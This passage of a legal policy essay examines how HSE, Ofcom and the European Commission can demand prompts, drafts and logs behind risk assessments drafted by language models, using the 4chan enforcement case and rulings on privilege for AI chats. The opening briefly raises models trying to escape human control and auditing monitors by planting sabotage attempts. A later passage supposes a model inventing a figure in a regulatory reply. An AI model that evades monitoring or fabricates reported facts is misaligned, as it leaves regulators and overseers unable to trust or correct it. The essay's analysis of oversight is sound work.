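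Even a fully independent auditor would need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. In the terms of ISAE 3000, the auditor lacks criteria. Developers could supply some of them before the science is settled. For example, a company could state in advance what share of planted sabotage attempts its monitoring must catch for a "low" rating to stand, and an auditor could then test the monitoring by planting the attempts.

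## What evidence a regulator can demand

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed. Regulators don't need a company's agreement, and they can demand evidence well beyond the finished assessment. The statutes that give HSE, Ofcom and the European Commission these powers don't mention prompts or drafting logs, so applying those statutes to a machine-drafted assessment means interpreting general wording. This is easy for Ofcom's powers, which date from 2023, and harder for HSE's, which date from 1974.

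### HSE inspectors

Section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an inspector enter a workplace at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous. The inspector can take measurements, photographs and samples, and can order the employer to leave things undisturbed. If a ladder has collapsed, the inspector can take it away and have it tested.

Inspectors can demand any document that safety law requires the employer to keep, such as the written findings of a risk assessment at a firm with five or more employees. They can also demand any other document they need to see for an examination or investigation. No safety law expressly requires a drafting log, so an inspector would have to show a need for it. That should be easy if someone has been hurt and the employer blames the software for missing the hazard, but it would be harder on a routine visit where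 nothing appears unsafe.

The inspector can also require anyone likely to have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The answers are inadmissible as evidence against the person who gave them or that person's spouse or civil partner. This protection does not mention the employer, so a supervisor who admits that nobody read the assessment may be giving evidence against the company.

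People must also give the inspector "facilities and assistance" with things under their control, which probably includes exporting a chat history. But section 20 does not expressly let an inspector make an employer create new evidence, for example by testing its drafting tool on 50 known hazards.

### Ofcom's notices, reports and interviews

Ofcom's main tool is the information notice. Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can demand "any information" it requires for its online safety work, including information the recipient would have to obtain or generate. It can send a notice to a platform, a former provider, or anyone else who appears to have the information or be able to get it. The demand must be proportionate to how Ofcom will use the information, and the notice must explain why Ofcom wants it.

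Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) explains that the regulator normally sends a draft notice first, so that the recipient can comment on the wording and deadline. Ofcom may skip this step in enforcement cases if it fears that someone will destroy documents. The guidance also says Ofcom can require a company to test its systems, for instance by running an algorithm on test data.

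The sections that follow add to this power:

- Under section 102, Ofcom can require a current or former officer of the company to explain a document it has produced. A director could have to explain a "low" rating that a model wrote.
- Under section 103, Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure it complies with the notice. That manager can then be prosecuted personally if the company commits an offence and they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it.
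- Under section 104, Ofcom can commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the platform has to pay. The platform's staff, former staff and relevant suppliers must help the expert.
- Sections 105 and 106 apply once Ofcom has opened an investigation. The platform must co-operate fully, and Ofcom can summon its officers and employees, past or present, to answer questions.
- Section 107 introduces further powers to enter premises, inspect them and carry out audits.

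Ofcom's power to appoint a skilled person is particularly useful when a model drafted the assessment. Ofcom could appoint a child-safety specialist to rate the grooming risk from the platform's raw data and compare the result with the model's draft. The supplier of the drafting software would probably have to help, because the duty to assist covers anyone who provides the platform with services related to the subject of the specialist's report.

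### The Commission's powers over algorithms

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a very large platform must give the Commission or its national regulator the data they need to check compliance. On request, it must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. The article names recommender systems. A model that writes risk assessments is arguably an algorithmic system too, but no court appears to have decided this.

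Article 67 lets the Commission request information in two ways. A platform can lawfully ignore a "simple request", but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The platform must answer a request made by formal decision. The Commission can also send either kind of request to other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, including the platform's auditors.

The Commission's interview power in Article 68 is weaker than Ofcom's, because it covers only people who agree to be interviewed. Article 69 partly compensates by allowing officials, during an inspection, to copy records, question staff and demand explanations of the company's IT systems, algorithms and business practices. Under Article 72, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts, and require a platform to retain documents. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve internal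 documents about future changes to its recommender system for the rest of that year.

### Penalties for silence and false answers

| Demand | Penalty for not answering | Penalty for a false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HSE inspector's requirement | Unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both | The same, if the person knew the answer was false or was reckless |
| Ofcom information notice | Civil penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; a provider can also face a criminal fine | The same civil penalty; a provider that knew or was reckless also commits an offence that carries up to two years in prison |
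| Ofcom interview | Criminal fine, unless there is a reasonable excuse | Criminal fine, if the person knew or was reckless |
| Commission request by decision | Up to 1% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 1% of annual turnover |

Suppose Ofcom asks a company how many of its moderators speak Polish, and a language model drafts a reply that invents a figure. A manager who sends it without checking has not knowingly lied, but a court could well find them reckless, since models are widely known to make things up. Even an innocent mistake can breach the civil duty to ensure the information is accurate in all material respects. In its *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (June 2025), Ofcom said it expected an appropriate senior manager to sign off the response.

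### What the powers reach in a drafting history

The table shows how the three sets of powers apply to the records that an assessment drafted by a language model can leave. HSE can demand a record only if the inspector needs it, and Ofcom only if the demand is proportionate.

| Item | Whether the powers reach it | What it could prove | If nobody kept it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Ofcom and the Commission, almost certainly; HSE, if needed for an investigation | What the company told the model, and whether it asked for a low rating | Staff can describe what they typed, with the usual faults of memory |
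| Source files | All three | Whether the ratings had evidence behind them | The rating is unsupported, and a very large platform may have breached its duty to keep "supporting documents" |
| Earlier drafts | As for prompts | Whether a rating fell without any new evidence | Emailed copies may survive; Ofcom expects platforms to keep earlier versions of the record, but not clearly every working draft |
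| Deleted hazards | As for prompts | That someone at the company had the danger in front of them | The regulator can look for the hazard itself in accident records or complaints |
| Edit history | Ofcom and the Commission, probably; HSE less certainly, because section 20 refers to "books or documents" | Who changed what, and whether the reasons came after the decision | File dates and backups may show part of it |
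| Review times | Ofcom can make the company compile them; HSE and the Commission can ask for existing records and question staff | That a review was too short to be real | The company loses one way of showing that a review took place |
| Tests of the model | Ofcom can probably order a new test; the Commission can ask how the company tested it; HSE can probably see only existing results | Whether the company had grounds to trust the tool | The company relied on a tool without showing that it worked |
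| Vendor contracts | All three | What the vendor promised, and how long it stores prompts | The vendor should have a copy |

"Reach" means only what a regulator may lawfully ask for. A sensible inspector would seldom ask a small employer for all eight items, and Ofcom would struggle to justify demanding 5,000 pages of logs to check one undisputed rating.

### Records that were deleted or sit with a vendor

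The June 2025 notice tells recipients who don't have the requested information, such as a log they never kept, to explain why, describe the searches they made, and offer the closest alternative. A platform that does this honestly has probably complied with the notice. But if a model proposed the ratings and the record doesn't show this, the platform may still have broken its separate duty to record how it carried out the assessment.

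Deleting material is much more serious after a notice arrives. A provider commits an offence if it destroys or alters information that a notice requires, intending to keep it from Ofcom, and the penalty can be two years in prison. The wording ties the offence to a notice, so it probably doesn't cover a chat history the company erased the month before. Many chat tools delete old conversations automatically, and a company that receives a notice should switch this off at once, because the offence also covers permitting destruction. The prosecution would still have to prove intent.

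Ofcom seems to have no general power to order a company to preserve its drafting logs in advance. In 2025 it gained the power to issue data preservation notices, but these concern the information of children who have died, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*. The Commission's retention orders are broader. Ofcom could get some of the same effect by sending an information notice early and asking for documents at regular intervals, which section 102 allows.

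The missing log will often be on a vendor's servers. In its June notice, Ofcom told 4chan that a company that outsources an activity is considered to hold its contractor's documents about that work. So if a platform pays a compliance firm to draft its assessment with a model, the platform is considered to hold the firm's prompts. The position is less clear if an employee used a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot's developer would probably deny that it was doing the platform's work. Ofcom also said in the notice that 4chan did not have to obtain from third parties any information it did not already hold.

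Ofcom can avoid the argument by sending a notice to the vendor. The vendor must answer, and Ofcom can enforce that duty with a civil penalty, although the criminal offences in section 109 apply only to the provider of the service. Ofcom can also demand documents held outside the UK. An HSE inspector can question "any person" with relevant information, but section 20 has no provision for documents abroad, so HSE would probably have to ask the employer to retrieve them. A legal power may still achieve little against a foreign company that refuses to recognise it.

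### 4chan's silence

4chan is an American message board where people post text and images without creating an account. Ofcom's *Provisional Decision* (2025) describes how the regulator tried to get 4chan's risk assessment. Ofcom offered an introductory meeting in March 2025 and again in April, but got no reply. On 14 April it sent an information notice to the three email addresses on the site's contact page, asking for a copy of the written record by 29 April. It opened an investigation on 10 June and asked for 4chan's worldwide revenue six days later, so that it could set a penalty. In July it sent everything again through 4chan's registered agent in Delaware, which confirmed that it had forwarded the email.

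On 13 October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring the two notices, the first fine under the Act. Ofcom added £100 a day for up to 60 days, and its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, confirms that the daily penalty reached its maximum of £6,000. Ofcom did not need to decide whether 4chan had ever assessed its risks, because even a company with no assessment had to reply and say so.

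In the second decision, on 19 March 2026, Ofcom found that 4chan had failed to carry out a suitable and sufficient illegal content risk assessment, and fined it £50,000. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), a case page since updated, also lists fines of £450,000 for the lack of effective age checks and £20,000 for missing terms of service, bringing the total to £520,000. 4chan had until 2 April to complete an assessment, after which it faced a further £200 a day until 1 June, or about £12,000.

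The £50,000 decision shows that a company cannot avoid a finding about its risk assessment by refusing to hand one over. But the company in that case had supplied nothing, so the decision is a poor guide to how Ofcom would treat a document that was complete and fluent but badly evidenced.

4chan argues that Ofcom has no jurisdiction over an American company with no physical presence or operations in the UK. In August 2025 it sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. According to Katten's *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, 4chan wants the court to declare that Ofcom's actions are inconsistent with the US Constitution and to block present and future enforcement. Ofcom replied that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, binds the American government and not foreign regulators.

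The objection is weak as an argument about the British statute. The Act applies to services with "links with the United Kingdom", wherever the provider is based, and a significant number of UK users is enough. 4chan told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that 7% of its users were British, which would be about 1.4 million people. Ofcom also used an outside estimate of 265,000 to 360,000 UK users a month, and it considered even hundreds of thousands significant.

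The objection is stronger in practice, because a British regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no British assets. For serious failures, however, Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw their services, or to make internet providers block the site (Ofcom, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, 2026).

Nobody has suggested that 4chan used a language model, but one could have written its risk assessment within the 15 days that Ofcom allowed for a reply to its notice. If 4chan had sent that assessment with its true date, Ofcom would have learned that the company had missed the March deadline and would still have had to judge the contents. If 4chan had presented it as the original from March, it would have given false information, and the creation date in the drafting log would have been the best evidence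 of that. Ofcom should expect more assessments drafted by a model in reply to a notice, since a plausible document now costs far less than a £20,000 fine.

### Whether a conversation with a model is privileged

Legal professional privilege lets people withhold certain communications with their lawyers from regulators and courts. Section 20 and section 100 both preserve it, so companies might hope to withhold their prompts by involving a lawyer.

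The best-known ruling on AI conversations is an American one, *United States v. Heppner*. A businessman charged with fraud had used Claude to prepare reports about his defence, which he later gave to his lawyers. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, held that the reports were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, its developer's privacy policy did not promise confidentiality, and the lawyers had not asked him to use it. Rakoff left open whether the reports would have been privileged if they had.

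Other American courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. A Colorado court ruled similarly in *Morgan v. V2X* in March. These rulings conflict with *Heppner* less than they first appear to, because they rested on a separate rule that protects a party's own preparation for a lawsuit. Few risk assessments would qualify for protection under either approach, because companies write them to find hazards or satisfy a regulator.

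The result is much the same under English law, though the reasoning differs. Legal advice privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to give or obtain legal advice. In *Prudential* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to accountants who advise on tax law, so it is very unlikely to cover conversations with a chatbot. Litigation privilege can cover communications with third parties, but only if the dominant purpose of those communications is to conduct litigation that is under way or reasonably expected.

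*Waugh v British Railways Board*, decided by the House of Lords in 1979, is the closest English case. A railwayman died in a collision, and his widow wanted the Board's internal accident report. The Board had prepared it partly for its solicitors and partly to make the railway safer. The judges ordered disclosure because litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. The argument for disclosing a routine risk assessment is even stronger, since the law requires the employer to make one whether or not anyone expects a claim.

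Copying a lawyer into the conversation would not change this. Under Ofcom's guidance, information is not privileged solely because someone sent it to or from a lawyer, and a company that withholds material as privileged must describe it and explain the claim. A solicitor's own use of a model to prepare advice about the assessment is probably privileged, though no English court appears to have decided the point. Pasting that advice into a public chatbot is risky, because the Upper Tribunal remarked in a recent immigration case that putting confidential documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege. That seems to overstate how public a private chat is, but a cautious company would still keep privileged advice out of such tools.

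### Evidence from outside the document

A complete drafting history would show how a company arrived at a rating, but not whether the rating was right. The Commission had someone buy products on Temu and established that Temu had underestimated its risks, without needing to know who or what wrote the assessment. In *Kennedy*, the most damaging document was the employer's own record of falls.

This kind of evidence is also harder for a company to shape. Staff can word their prompts with an inspector in mind, but they can't easily control what happens when the inspector climbs the ladder or when Ofcom opens a test account in a child's name. Ofcom could require the hypothetical craft-video app to run its detection tool only on the grooming cases that users or the police had found. The tool would detect 6 of the 15, which would show the problem with the "low" rating without anyone opening the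 log.

Interviews can be almost as useful. An inspector can ask the manager who signed a warehouse assessment to put it away and describe the three most dangerous jobs on the site. Someone who examined the risks will do this easily, whether or not a model wrote the text. If the manager can't, even a perfect edit history is unlikely to show that the assessment is adequate. Drivers and moderators are also worth asking, because they know what goes wrong in practice and usually didn't help draft the assessment.

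Drafting history is more important where outside evidence is scarce. Some harms are so rare or well hidden that a year without incidents proves very little, and a new feature has no incident record yet. The history can also show what the company knew. If a child is harmed through a group chat, outside evidence can show that the chat made the harm possible, but an earlier draft may be the only evidence that the model had listed this risk and an employee had deleted it. That would greatly affect the size of a penalty.

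This suggests that a regulator with limited staff should first use complaints, tests and interviews to find a few ratings that look wrong, then demand the drafting history for those ratings. A narrow request is easier to justify as proportionate, and it is more likely to produce a small set of relevant pages that staff have time to read.

### Whether companies should have to disclose AI use

At present, a regulator that wants to know whether a model wrote an assessment generally has to ask. It would not need to if every assessment had to state whether a model was used and name the tool. Ofcom would also need this information to spot a hazard that, say, 20 platforms may all have missed because they used the same drafting tool.

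The first objection to disclosure is that if regulators treat "a model drafted this" as a warning sign, candid companies will attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. This would be a serious problem with a voluntary label, and a worse one if the label triggered the presumption of inadequacy that the Molly Rose Foundation and others asked Ofcom to adopt. A company whose specialists spent a week correcting a model's draft would have a reason to hide it.

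The objection is much weaker if every provider has to answer the same question under penalty. Ofcom already sends information notices to dozens of providers at a time, and it could add a question about drafting without new legislation. Knowingly giving a false answer would be a crime. Providers would also have little publicity to fear. In January 2026 a member of the public asked to see parts of Meta's children's risk assessments, and Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) explains that the law barred Ofcom from releasing them without Meta's consent.

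The other, stronger objection is that disclosure distracts from content. Nearly every company will soon use a model somewhere in its paperwork, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from a yes-or-no box. A rule that applied only to "mostly" automated documents would lead to arguments about percentages, and it would not cover the police report with the invented football match. Officials might also spend time checking who wrote a paragraph when they should be checking whether it is true.

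A regulator could avoid most of these difficulties by asking only whether a model proposed or rated any of the hazards and, if so, who checked its work and against what evidence. A firm that used a model only to tidy a supervisor's notes could answer no, while a platform that relied on one for its ratings would have to name a person and a source of evidence, which the regulator could then test. Ofcom has good reason to ask the largest platforms this routinely. Small employers don't normally send their assessments to anyone, so a general duty to disclose this information would mostly give them another form to fill in, when an inspector could ask them during a visit.
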